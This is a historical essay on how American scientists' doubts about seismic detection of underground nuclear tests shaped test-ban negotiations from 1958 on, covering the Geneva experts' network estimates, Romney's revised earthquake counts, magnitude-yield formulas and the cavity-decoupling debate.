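# Expert doubts about verification in the nuclear test-ban debates, 1958 to the present

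## Test bans and how an underground explosion is detected

A nuclear test ban is an agreement by which states give up some or all of their test explosions of nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a complete ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. In 1963 they settled for a partial one, which left underground tests legal. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a complete ban that the United States had signed in 1996. From 1958 on, some American weapons scientists and government seismologists (specialists in earthquakes and the waves they send out) argued that nobody could police a ban on underground explosions, and this doubt influenced both the 1963 agreement and the 1999 vote.

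Fallout was the first reason for wanting a ban. In 1954 the American test Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, over twice what its designers expected. Its radioactive dust sickened all 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died that September. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on tests the same year. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (CTBT stands for comprehensive test ban treaty), recount how the chemist Linus Pauling predicted that continued tests in the air would cause more cancer deaths, while Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons, concluded that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did.

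Concern about nuclear testing went beyond fallout. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* (1985) describes how each new test series, with more and bigger explosions, reminded the public what a nuclear war would be like. Supporters of a ban hoped to slow the arms race and, increasingly, to keep more countries from developing nuclear weapons. Military and civilian officials in Washington replied that the need for more advanced weapons far outweighed any immediate danger to health.

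Three treaties mark the course of the argument.

| Treaty | What it bans | Verification terms | US Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and any whose debris crosses a border | None of its own; each side relies on national technical means | Approved it in September 1963, by 80 votes to 19 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | National technical means and an exchange of test-site data; new verification protocol by 1990 | Approved it in 1990 |
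| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Worldwide network of sensors, national technical means and, once in force, on-site inspections | Rejected it in October 1999 |

A kiloton is about the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a weapon's yield is the energy it releases. A companion treaty of 1976 extended the 150-kiloton limit to explosions for peaceful purposes. "National technical means" covers whatever a state can observe without entering the other's territory, satellites above all. None of the treaties that use the phrase defines it, as SIPRI's *Technology and politics* (1985) points out; the Americans did not want to list their more sensitive methods for the Soviets. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.)

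A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so doubts about verification could block one if just over a third of those senators shared them. The exception for underground tests also turned out to be large. In the three decades after the talks of the early 1960s failed, six countries carried out over 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Why burial leaves mainly seismic waves

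Nuclear explosions in the air or under water are hard to hide. A bomb exploded in the air produces a flash that satellites can detect, a radio pulse, a pressure wave too low in pitch to hear, and radioactive debris that the wind carries abroad. The United States learned of the first Soviet test, in 1949, by collecting such debris. Water carries sound so well that the sensors navies laid to listen for submarines would pick up an explosion. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) repeats a 2002 estimate that the 1996 treaty's sensor network, once complete, would detect an underwater explosion as small as one ton.

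Burying the explosion removes nearly all of this evidence. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada, and for the first time all the radioactive products stayed in the ground. When Eastern and Western scientists met in Geneva the next summer, they agreed that only seismic waves would reveal a test buried that deep. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) describes two later methods, which are detecting radioactive gases that can seep up through cracks in the rock and using satellite radar to measure the ground sinking by a centimetre or less. But seepage is uncertain and the ground does not always sink, so detection still depends mostly on seismology.

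The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress on science, explained the physics of an underground nuclear explosion in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Within a microsecond, the explosion creates a bubble of vaporised rock at about a million degrees and a pressure of several million atmospheres. A shock wave moves outward and crushes the surrounding rock. The wave weakens as it spreads, until it only compresses the rock, which then springs back. These oscillations travel through the Earth as seismic waves.

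How much of an explosion's energy goes into seismic waves depends on the ground. An explosion in soft rock can have ten or more times the yield of one tamped, or packed tightly, in hard rock and still produce the same signal. A tester could also try to muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a method called decoupling.

An underground explosion produces several kinds of seismic waves. P-waves are pulses of compression and expansion, like sound in air; they pass through the deep Earth and arrive first. S-waves shake the rock from side to side, travel more slowly and cannot cross liquids. Surface waves travel along the ground at about three kilometres per second and arrive last, usually with the largest swings. Beyond about 2,000 kilometres, a station records mainly waves that have travelled through the deep Earth or along the surface. Closer in, it also records "regional"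 waves, which travel through the crust and the top of the mantle and are stronger and richer in high frequencies. This affected diplomacy because, in a country as large as the Soviet Union, the regional waves from a small explosion could be recorded only from inside the country.

Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude. The one that matters most here, written mb, comes from the P-wave:

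mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q

A is the amplitude of the ground's motion, T is the period of the wave (the time one full cycle takes), and Q is a correction for the distance and depth of the source. Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference of one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude.

### From a tremor to a yield

Monitoring starts with detecting that something happened. Instruments of the 1980s could register ground motion of a hundred-millionth of a centimetre, about the spacing of atoms. The obstacle was noise, because wind, ocean waves, traffic and distant earthquakes keep the ground moving all the time. Putting instruments down boreholes helps, and so does grouping them in an array. An operator who knows a wave's speed and direction can shift the recordings so that the signal lines up on all of them, then add them together. With 25 instruments, the signal grows 25-fold, while noise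 that is independent from one instrument to the next grows only about fivefold. In 1985, an array of that size in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times the noise.

The next step is to locate the source. P-waves travel faster than S-waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance, and timings from several stations fix the position. The hard part is working out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Richards and Zavales estimate that roughly ten earthquakes a day, worldwide, produce waves about as large as Rainier's. Location also rules out many events as explosions. Nobody drills a test shaft ten kilometres deep, so a deeper source cannot be a test. Depth and implausible location alone were enough to class over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes.

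Identification means telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so in principle the first P-wave moves the ground upward at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other. This produces mostly S-waves, along with P-waves that begin with a push in some directions and a pull in others. The direction of first motion was the only test the Geneva scientists of 1958 accepted. It requires clear records, because a weak first movement easily disappears in the noise and one clear downward reading would be enough to rule out an explosion. Seismologists later found a better test, which compares the strength of surface waves with that of P-waves.

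Detecting a seismic event is different from identifying it as an explosion or an earthquake. Identification requires a clear signal, so the smallest event a network can identify is at least as large as the smallest it can detect, and often larger. Events between those two sizes can be detected but not identified. The United States wanted on-site inspections for these events, but the Soviet Union feared that inspections would be a pretext for spying.

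Last comes yield estimation, which matters most for a treaty with a limit, like that of 1974. Seismologists fit a line to explosions of known yield Y:

mb = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constants a and b come from experience at a particular site, and a varies most with the rock. If analysts use the Nevada value of a where the rock transmits waves better, they will overestimate the yield of every test there. They adjust for this with a bias correction. Even with a good correction, the measurements scatter, and seismologists describe the scatter by a "factor of uncertainty". A factor of two means that the true yield has a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate.

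### How much undetected cheating is tolerable

All of that is technical and in principle measurable, but whether a treaty is "verifiable" is a different question. The Congressional Research Service calls the technical capability "monitoring" and uses "verification" for whether that capability is adequate for a country's security.

SIPRI's *The politics of verification* (1985) separates the technical question from the political one. An engineer can use the noise at each station and the rate at which waves weaken with distance to calculate the chance that a network will detect an explosion of a given size. How high that chance should be is a political judgement. A cautious government may demand 90 per cent, while someone else may think that 30 per cent would deter any sensible cheat. If each test runs an independent 30 per cent risk of detection, a programme of three tests runs a risk of about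 66 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on what the cheat stands to gain, which seismology cannot measure.

The Office of Technology Assessment compared the verification problem to a treaty that keeps two countries on opposite banks of a frozen river. The thinness of the ice represents the chance of getting caught, the depth of the water represents the penalty, and the goods on the far bank represent the reward. If the penalty is severe and the reward is small, even a fairly low chance of getting caught will deter a violation. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of detection and still disagree about whether it is enough to deter cheating.

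The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations required verification to be "adequate", meaning that American intelligence could detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended this standard by arguing that a cheat would face a "double bind", since any violation would be detected in time unless it was too small to matter.

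The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective". Its first arms-control director, Eugene Rostow, wanted verification also to limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations. SIPRI judged the change little more than semantic, and later usage partly supports this. The Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2008), written in support of the treaty, quotes the negotiator Paul Nitze, who told the Senate in hearings on a 1988 missile treaty that "effective" meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. That definition is very nearly the same as the old "adequate" standard. Secretary of State James Baker then made the standard somewhat stricter by asking that verification also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

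For nuclear tests, Brown's argument works only if the smallest militarily significant test is larger than the largest test a country can hide. A test is militarily significant if it teaches the tester something that changes the military balance. A 1995 panel of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found that half-kiloton tests would bring only minimal gains in developing a new design. The National Research Council repeated an earlier finding that Russia and China could learn useful things from small hidden tests, but that this would add little to the threat they already posed. Opponents of the 1996 treaty respond that low-yield explosions are militarily significant.

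Some people reject the test of significance altogether. SIPRI describes two such schools. The "legalistic" school objects to every breach because even small ones show bad faith. The "metaphysical" school's maxim is "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true of any country and any monitoring network, because anything found was not successfully hidden. No evidence could count against the maxim, so no improvement in monitoring could satisfy someone who reasons from it.

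The 1996 treaty adds to the difficulty because it is a zero-yield ban, which forbids even the smallest explosion that draws energy from a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Every monitoring network has a threshold below which it cannot detect explosions. The American government's commentary in FAS's *Article IV* notes that the treaty sets no figure for what its monitoring must achieve. A Livermore paper of the mid-1980s, *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, had already called a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", since no technology could give absolute assurance about very small explosions. That is correct if "verifiable" means certain. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article in *Science* from the same laboratory, accepted the same technical limit but left the acceptable level of risk to political and military judgement, and both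 positions are consistent with the seismology.

### Who gave the advice

Presidents and senators could not assess any of this themselves, so they relied on a fairly small group of experts. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineered most of the rest of the weapon. These three laboratories knew better than anyone what could be learned from a small test. They also did much of the research on detecting other countries' tests. A complete ban would have ended a central part of their work, which gave them an obvious interest in opposing one, though that doesn't show that their technical claims were wrong.

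The Air Force ran the American detection system, through what is now the Air Force Technical Applications Center, and its seismologists had the best data. Most of that data was secret, so outsiders found their judgements hard to check. University seismologists worked openly but began with little data. In 1958 only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised seismology, mostly with paper records that they seldom shared. The university seismologists' standing grew as they gathered more data. Sykes and Evernden (1982), two prominent seismologists, argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even against extreme attempts at evasion.

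President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Led by James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the committee gave Eisenhower advice separate from that of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the weapons laboratories. It told him that the United States could monitor a test ban and would gain from one.

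Scientists who had worked on nuclear weapons were on both sides of the debate. Hans Bethe, the committee's most prominent advocate of a ban, had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who opposed him, came from Livermore, as did Harold Brown. In 1958 Brown helped draw up the most demanding proposal for a monitoring network, and two decades later, as defence secretary, he told the Senate that verification need only be adequate.

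The Office of Technology Assessment observed that treaties make monitoring easier and more accurate because they include data exchanges and other provisions to aid it. A doubt strong enough to block a treaty therefore also blocks some of the means of settling that doubt. Doubts can also have the opposite effect, if governments respond by funding research that removes the grounds for them. Judging the men who said that nobody could police an underground test ban therefore means asking both whether they were right and whether their doubts helped make a ban harder to police.

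## The Geneva experts of 1958 and the revised estimates of 1959

For a year after September 1957, Rainier was the only fully contained nuclear test that seismologists could study. The Livermore laboratory had begun testing underground partly to avoid weather delays. In 1956 Gerald Johnson, who ran its tests, sometimes waited up to three weeks for winds that would carry fallout somewhere acceptable. Rainier's 1.7-kiloton device was buried in tuff, a soft rock made of volcanic ash, 800 feet from the nearest open air. When it exploded, the top of the mesa above it rose about a foot and fell back, but most observers two and a half miles away felt nothing.

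The Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismometers had detected the Rainier explosion no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. At that range, a network to police the Soviet Union would need closely spaced stations across the whole country. Scientists who knew the figure was wrong protested, and the commission raised it to 3,700 kilometres because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. The new figure was also doubtful, because Richards and Zavales report that the Alaskan record has many wiggles of about the same size within 24 hours. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* prints the trace with an arrow marking the explosion, which is hard to pick out otherwise. Someone could find the signal at that distance if they knew when Rainier went off, but monitors policing a ban would not know the time of a secret test.

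### The Bethe Panel

In January 1958 Eisenhower approved a study of whether a test ban could be monitored, and Killian assigned it to a panel under Hans Bethe. The panel included members from both weapons laboratories, among them Harold Brown, and from the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. All of them concurred in the report that went to the National Security Council at the start of April. The US State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* records their finding that a practical system could detect and identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small underground ones. Richards and Zavales give the panel's network as 24 stations in the Soviet Union. The declassified report gives about 70 for the Soviet Union and China together, plus occasional overflights and inspection teams with a right of immediate access.

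In 1958 the council's executive secretary, James Lay, attached technical appendices to his *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* estimating how many tremors inspectors would have to visit. Each year the two countries had about 2,500 tremors at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test. With about 43 seismic stations, analysts could recognise about 88 per cent of them as earthquakes. That left about 300 a year for inspectors to visit, or 35 if they ignored anything weaker than 5 kilotons. Even then, proving that a test had taken place would take luck and hard work, because seismometers could place an event only to within about five miles, while most of Rainier's radioactive products lay in a shell 55 feet in radius. Inspectors would have to find the tunnel and drill into the right spot.

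The weakest part of the panel's estimates was the conversion from yield to seismic signal. The panel used a rule drawn from quarry blasts, that the amplitude of ground motion grows as the 1.2 power of the yield, although theory suggested the square root. Under this rule, a 20-kiloton test in Nevada would measure about magnitude 5.5, scaled up from Rainier's 4.2. The formula that seismologists later fitted to Nevada tests gives about 5.0, which means a signal only a third as strong. The rule therefore overstated the size of the earthquakes that could be mistaken for a 5-kiloton test, and so understated how many there were. Brown and Bethe saw that the rule had to fail at some yield, since it implied that at about 100 kilotons all the explosion's energy would become seismic waves, and they called for experiments.

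Teller was wrong to complain that the panel had completely ignored deliberate evasion. Brown and Bethe wrote an appendix on concealment, in which they warned that a tester who chose the right ground might make 10 kilotons look like 1 and perhaps, with more difficulty, 50 look like 5. They also considered firing the device in a large excavated chamber, an idea that the physicist Albert Latter soon developed into a much more alarming theory. But Lay restricted copies of the report to a handful of agencies, so most people who heard Teller's charge could not check it.

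The panel was also more cautious about policy than its reputation suggests, and could not agree on whether a ban would leave the United States militarily better or worse off. But later in April, the President's Science Advisory Committee told Eisenhower that the country would gain.

### The Conference of Experts

Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides meet before the diplomats did, and called their studies "the necessary preliminaries" to a political decision. The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow automatically, but the Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was feasible. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he expected the American experts to need no political guidance. His department sent three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat.

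The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 and held 30 sessions. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet side, proposed 100 to 110 control posts worldwide. He based their spacing on detecting the sound of explosions in the air and argued that the world's existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. The Western scientists disagreed, estimating that those stations could identify only 5 per cent of events equivalent to a kiloton or more, 50 per cent of those above 5 kilotons and 90 per cent of those above 20. Their planned method of telling explosions from earthquakes also made them distrust stations run by the country under suspicion.

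Under the first-motion method, a single clear downward reading would be enough to stop treating a seismic event as a possible nuclear test. At most stations, however, anyone could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires.

Two young American physicists, Brown and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation (a research institute that worked for the Air Force), calculated that the method would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more anywhere on Earth. The number was so high because the signal was weak and they insisted on clear readings of the first motion at five stations. Fedorov said that the Soviet Union would not accept such a system.

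William Penney, the head of the British delegation, found the compromise by accepting a less demanding target. He proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships to listen for tests in the air and under water. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, but only a small percentage at 1 kiloton. His plan needed far fewer than the 650 stations mostly because it rested on a different choice about how small a test mattered, which the scientists had no special authority to make.

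The conference closed on 21 August, with both sides recommending a system based on Penney's plan. Inspectors would still have to examine the 10 percent of larger events that nobody could identify. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans 100. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference by Herbert Scoville, who had represented the agency on the Bethe Panel, also warned of perhaps 100 demands for inspection a year. The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted one for every suspicious event that remained unidentified, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

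Teller and other critics argued that the delegates had played down the system's limits and had not discussed deliberate evasion. "In the contest between the bootlegger and the police," Teller wrote that year, "the bootlegger has a great advantage." The charge is more accurate for the conference than for the Bethe Panel, but it is still too strong. The Western scientists had worried about rewired seismometers, and Scoville's account mentions talk of shielding a bomb to suppress its radio signal. But the 5-kiloton figure applied to a test that no one tried to hide, in ground like Rainier's, and a cheat would choose ground better suited to concealment.

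### What Hardtack II changed

In October 1958, shortly before the diplomats met, the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. According to Richards and Zavales, only two gave seismic data good enough to judge the Geneva system by: Logan, of 5 kilotons, and Blanca, of about 20. Air Force seismologists analysed the recordings, and senior officials met in Washington on 30 December to hear the results. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that the signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as Rainier had led the experts to expect. Beyond 2,000 kilometres, the first motion was also a smaller part of the signal than they had thought, so noise would hide it more often. The seismologists concluded that what the Geneva experts had said about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about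 20 KT".

Modest changes in the signal can greatly raise the yield needed for detection. The seismologists now also wanted the first motion to be three times the noise, where they had earlier accepted twice. If the signal is 60 per cent as strong as expected and the requirement is one and a half times as high, an explosion must produce 2.5 times the signal that had seemed sufficient in Geneva. Because signals grow more slowly than yields, the yield must increase by a larger factor. If amplitude rises as the two-thirds power of the yield, as in a formula the Americans used soon afterwards, 2.5 times the signal takes about four times the yield, which raises the threshold from 5 kilotons to about 20.

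The evidence for all this was thin, and the seismologists themselves called their data inadequate. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, said that the new recordings were much more reliable than Rainier's but that further tests could raise or lower the figures. He added that the ability to detect explosions had hardly changed and that the difficulty was in identifying them. The seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06 after deciding that the seven best stations near the test had given abnormally large readings, but each figure had an uncertainty of 0.4, more than twice the size of the correction.

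On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that earthquakes equivalent to a given yield were perhaps ten to fifteen times as numerous as the experts had estimated. The Soviets suspected a manoeuvre and for months refused to consider the data. In Washington a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner looked for ways to improve seismic monitoring to offset the higher estimate.

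### Romney's testimony

Carl Romney took the new estimates to Congress. He had worked since 1949 on detecting Soviet tests, first for an Air Force contractor, and had become the Defense Department's leading specialist in seismic detection. Early in 1959 he testified that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, compared with the experts' estimate of 20 to 100. Between 100 and 500 of these would be in the Soviet Union and China. No Soviet government was likely to admit hundreds of inspection teams a year, so anyone who accepted these figures would find it hard to trust a treaty.

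Richards and Zavales compare his figures with those that seismologists accepted later.

| | Romney, 1959 | Accepted later |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide, magnitude 4 or more | 20,000 | about 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a network like Penney's could reliably detect | about 4 to 4.5 | about 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations |
| Soviet and Chinese events a year indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton test | 100 to 500 | about zero |

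American estimates, extrapolated from the earthquakes of 1932 and 1936, put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 at 100 a year. By 1962, newer data had reduced that figure to about 40. The detection figure is less clearly a mistake, because Romney was describing the network then under discussion, and some of the later improvement came from instruments and techniques that did not exist in 1959. Still, he underestimated that network's capability by about one unit of magnitude, a factor of ten in the signal.

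### From magnitude to yield

Romney's third problem was the conversion between magnitude and yield, which American and Soviet scientists argued about openly when they met again in Geneva in November and December 1959. Romney and the Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko had the same recordings but drew different lines through the points, and Barth shows how much depended on the difference.

Riznichenko wanted to leave out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. These lie in a "shadow zone", where a layer of slower rock deep in the upper mantle bends the waves away and weakens them. He also rejected two Californian stations whose readings were much lower than the rest. Leaving out these readings raised the average magnitude of Blanca from 4.8 to 5.1. Romney replied that the American side used all the data, and John Tukey, a mathematician on that side, told the Soviets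 that other statisticians would look at them "in a very peculiar way".

The Soviets had a valid argument about the shadow zone. A magnitude is meant to be the same at any recording distance, and weak readings from the zone were lowering the average. But the Soviets also excluded the smaller explosions and recalculated other magnitudes, and all their changes made monitoring look easier, while the Americans' choices all made it look harder. Barth finds no sign that anyone told the American scientists to disagree, and no proof that the Soviets doubted their own case. Yet every scientist present, including Bethe, who wanted a ban, took his own country's side on the data.

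The lines the two sides drew appear below, along with the formula Romney was apparently using by 1960 and two that seismologists fitted decades later using data from many more explosions. Y is the yield in kilotons.

| Source of the formula | Magnitude | Magnitude of a 1 kt test | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959 | 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 13 kt |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | 4.2 + (2/3) log Y | 4.2 | 7 kt |
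| Romney, 1960 | 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | 3.9 | 19 kt |
| Nevada, wet tuff, 1981 | 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | about 10 kt |
| Main Soviet test site, 1992 | 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | 2.5 kt |

In 1960 the United States proposed magnitude 4.75 as the limit for underground tests. Under Romney's formula, 4.75 minus 3.9 leaves 0.85. Dividing by two-thirds gives 1.275, and ten to the power 1.275 is about 19. The Americans therefore took an event of that magnitude to be a test of about 19 kilotons. The later formulas give about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the site in Kazakhstan that the Soviets went on to use.

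The gap between 19 and 10 arises because Romney's formula has a different slope from the later Nevada one. The two agree almost exactly for a 1-kiloton test but diverge as the yield rises, and in 1959 Romney had very few larger explosions from which to fix the slope. The gap between 10 and 2.5 comes from the rock, which makes an explosion in Kazakhstan send a much stronger P-wave to distant stations than an equal one in Nevada. The two delegations were arguing over Nevada explosions to settle a question about Soviet territory, and even the Soviets' optimistic line underestimated the signals from their own test site.

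Nobody could have measured this in 1959, because the Soviet Union did not test underground until 1961, but there were hints. Brown and Bethe had written in 1958 that hard rock would almost certainly give a stronger signal than Rainier's tuff. In March 1960 the Soviets exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported seismic waves as strong as those from 5 kilotons under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter said he did not accept the report because the Soviets had given no confirming details. Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5, so the Soviet report was right.

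The choice of formula also determined how many earthquakes could be mistaken for a small test. In 1958 the experts estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. In 1959 the Americans raised the estimate to 25,000, while the Soviets cut it first to 7,400 and then to 3,000. A rough check, using the later figures and the rule of thumb that earthquakes become about ten times as common with each unit down the magnitude scale, gives about 9,000 for a test in Nevada tuff and under 3,000 for one at the Soviet site. The 1958 estimate was therefore about right for Nevada and the final Soviet estimate about right for Kazakhstan, although the Soviets had reached theirs by trimming the Nevada data.

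The same rule roughly explains why Romney's estimate of 100 to 500 Soviet and Chinese events a year was too high. His formula gives a 5-kiloton test a magnitude of 4.4, while the later formula for Kazakhstan gives almost 5.0, where earthquakes are about a quarter as common. He also started with about 2.7 times too many earthquakes. Together these errors inflated his estimate about elevenfold. Without them it would have been roughly 10 to 50 a year, a range that includes the Bethe Panel's figure of 35. Reducing the number to zero required a better way of identifying earthquakes, which he did not have.

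### First motion fails

The optimists had also made a large mistake. Penney's figure of 90 per cent at 5 kilotons depended on first motion, which proved very unreliable in practice because noise so often hid it. In its appendix to the Bethe report, the Air Force had already doubted that the method would be much use at long range below 5 kilotons, but the Geneva experts adopted it anyway.

The Hardtack recordings showed that the Geneva experts' one means of identification was weaker than they had believed, and that finding held up. The standard verdict on the Hardtack data is therefore a little too simple. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that the new American information wrongly suggested that the experts had understated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. The information was indeed wrong as a forecast, and Romney's numbers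 were wrong by a wide margin.

Romney and his colleagues erred mainly in treating the limits of first motion as the limits of seismology. Others in Washington did not make this mistake. Within weeks of the Hardtack analysis, Killian instructed the Berkner Panel to look for criteria other than first motion. Romney gave his own account of these disputes in interviews with Barth (Romney 1998, *Oral history interview with Carl Romney*) and in a 2009 memoir, *Detecting the Bomb*. During the 1960s he became a central figure in developing the Defense Department's new detection systems, which overturned his testimony.

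## Hiding a test in a large cavity: the decoupling argument

Romney's estimates concerned tests that nobody tried to hide. Early in 1959, soon after the Hardtack results reached Washington, Albert Latter worked out how a tester might hide one. He calculated that a device exploded in the middle of a large enough cavity deep underground could produce a seismic signal as much as 300 times weaker than the same device packed tightly in rock. An explosion of 300 kilotons, more than twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might then look like one of 1 kiloton, which the network proposed in Geneva could seldom identify.

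The number 300 is a decoupling factor, the ratio between the signals of a tamped and a decoupled explosion of equal yield. The magnitude falls by the logarithm of the factor, so a factor of 300 lowers it by about 2.5 units. Smaller earthquakes are much more common, so a test muffled that well would be hidden among about 300 times as many earthquakes as a tamped test of the same yield.

### Why a cavity muffles the blast

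A tamped explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it outward permanently. The strength of its low-frequency waves is roughly proportional to the new space this opens up. In a large cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the wall, so it presses on the wall less hard. If the pressure is low enough, the rock stays elastic, which means it gives slightly and springs back. Most of the energy then remains in the cavity as hot, compressed gas. Seismologists call such an explosion fully decoupled, although it still sends out some waves. Enlarging the cavity further does not weaken the low-frequency waves.

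The necessary size follows from the pressure of the gas, which is proportional to the energy released divided by the volume of the cavity. Latter's rule was that this pressure, P, should be no more than half the pressure from the weight of the rock above:

P ≤ ½ρgh

Here ρ is the density of the rock, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. Rock is strong when squeezed but weak when stretched, so the weight above must keep the cavity wall squeezed while the gas pushes outward. P is proportional to the yield Y divided by the volume V, and the limit on P is proportional to depth, so the smallest volume required is proportional to Y/h. Doubling the yield or halving the depth doubles that volume. The radius grows only as the cube root of the volume, so eight times the yield at the same depth needs twice the radius.

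A cavity for hiding a test can be too deep or too shallow. Salt is the easiest material in which to make a large cavity, but it flows slowly under pressure, so an empty cavity more than about a kilometre down tends to close. In the 1980s the Soviet Union set off 15 nuclear explosions in salt near the mouth of the Volga to make storage space for gas products. According to the National Research Council, most of the cavities, and perhaps all, had closed completely within several years. If a cavity is too shallow, the gas may break through to the surface or the ground may collapse. *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (Sykes, 2000) gives the example of a 1.1-kiloton Soviet explosion in salt only 165 metres down, which left a crater that satellites can still photograph.

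### Latter's theory and the Cowboy shots

The panel under Lloyd Berkner considered Latter's idea on 5 and 6 March 1959. In *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, Berkner called it the most promising of several proposals the panel had considered for concealing tests. But the panel expected much less from it than Latter did. Richards and Zavales report that the panel concluded a tester could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock.

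Soviet officials were outraged, and asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend time and money on ways of breaking it. Latter and Bethe presented the theory at the scientists' meeting in Geneva at the end of 1959. "The Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole," Bethe recalled, since it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several sessions the Soviet scientists accepted the theory but objected that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The British, however, had exploded small charges of TNT in cavities that summer, and the results seemed to support Latter.

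The Americans ran their own trial, Project Cowboy, over the winter of 1959–60. They set off chemical explosives in two spherical cavities in salt, 12 and 30 feet across and about 800 feet down, and compared the signals with those of tamped charges. The cavities at first appeared to muffle the explosions by a factor of 100 to 150, but later analysis reduced this to about 70. Chemical explosives turned out to be less efficient in a large cavity than when tamped, so part of the apparent muffling came from a weaker explosion.

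Latter's colleagues saw the results as a success. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* concluded that the principle was correct and that 300 was still the best estimate of the decoupling factor. This conflicts with Cowboy less than it seems to, because RAND was comparing a hole in salt with a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff, whereas the Cowboy factor compares a hole and a tamped explosion that were both in salt. RAND also concluded that making a cavity somewhat too small for its explosion would reduce the decoupling only gradually. It therefore thought a tester could hide a 20-kiloton explosion from the Geneva network in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed. *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and colleagues, 1960) went a little further. It expected an undersized cavity in salt about a kilometre down to give a factor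 at least as large as Cowboy's undersized cavities had given, and possibly much larger.

In 1960 Teller and Latter told Congress that placing heat-absorbing material such as carbon in the cavity could raise the decoupling factor to 2,000, reducing the magnitude by 3.3 units. Very small nuclear explosions in Nevada later showed no such gain. At the 1960 hearings Teller also said he had a hunch that further progress would favour concealment, while Bethe thought the next advances should favour detection.

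### Sterling and Azgir

No one tried the idea with a nuclear explosion until 1966. Two years earlier the United States had set off Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kilotons, in a salt dome in Mississippi. Salmon left a stable cavity about 17 metres in radius. On 3 December 1966 the United States exploded a second device, Sterling, inside that cavity, with a yield of 0.38 kilotons. Seismologists could then compare a tamped explosion with one in a cavity, in the same place and the same rock.

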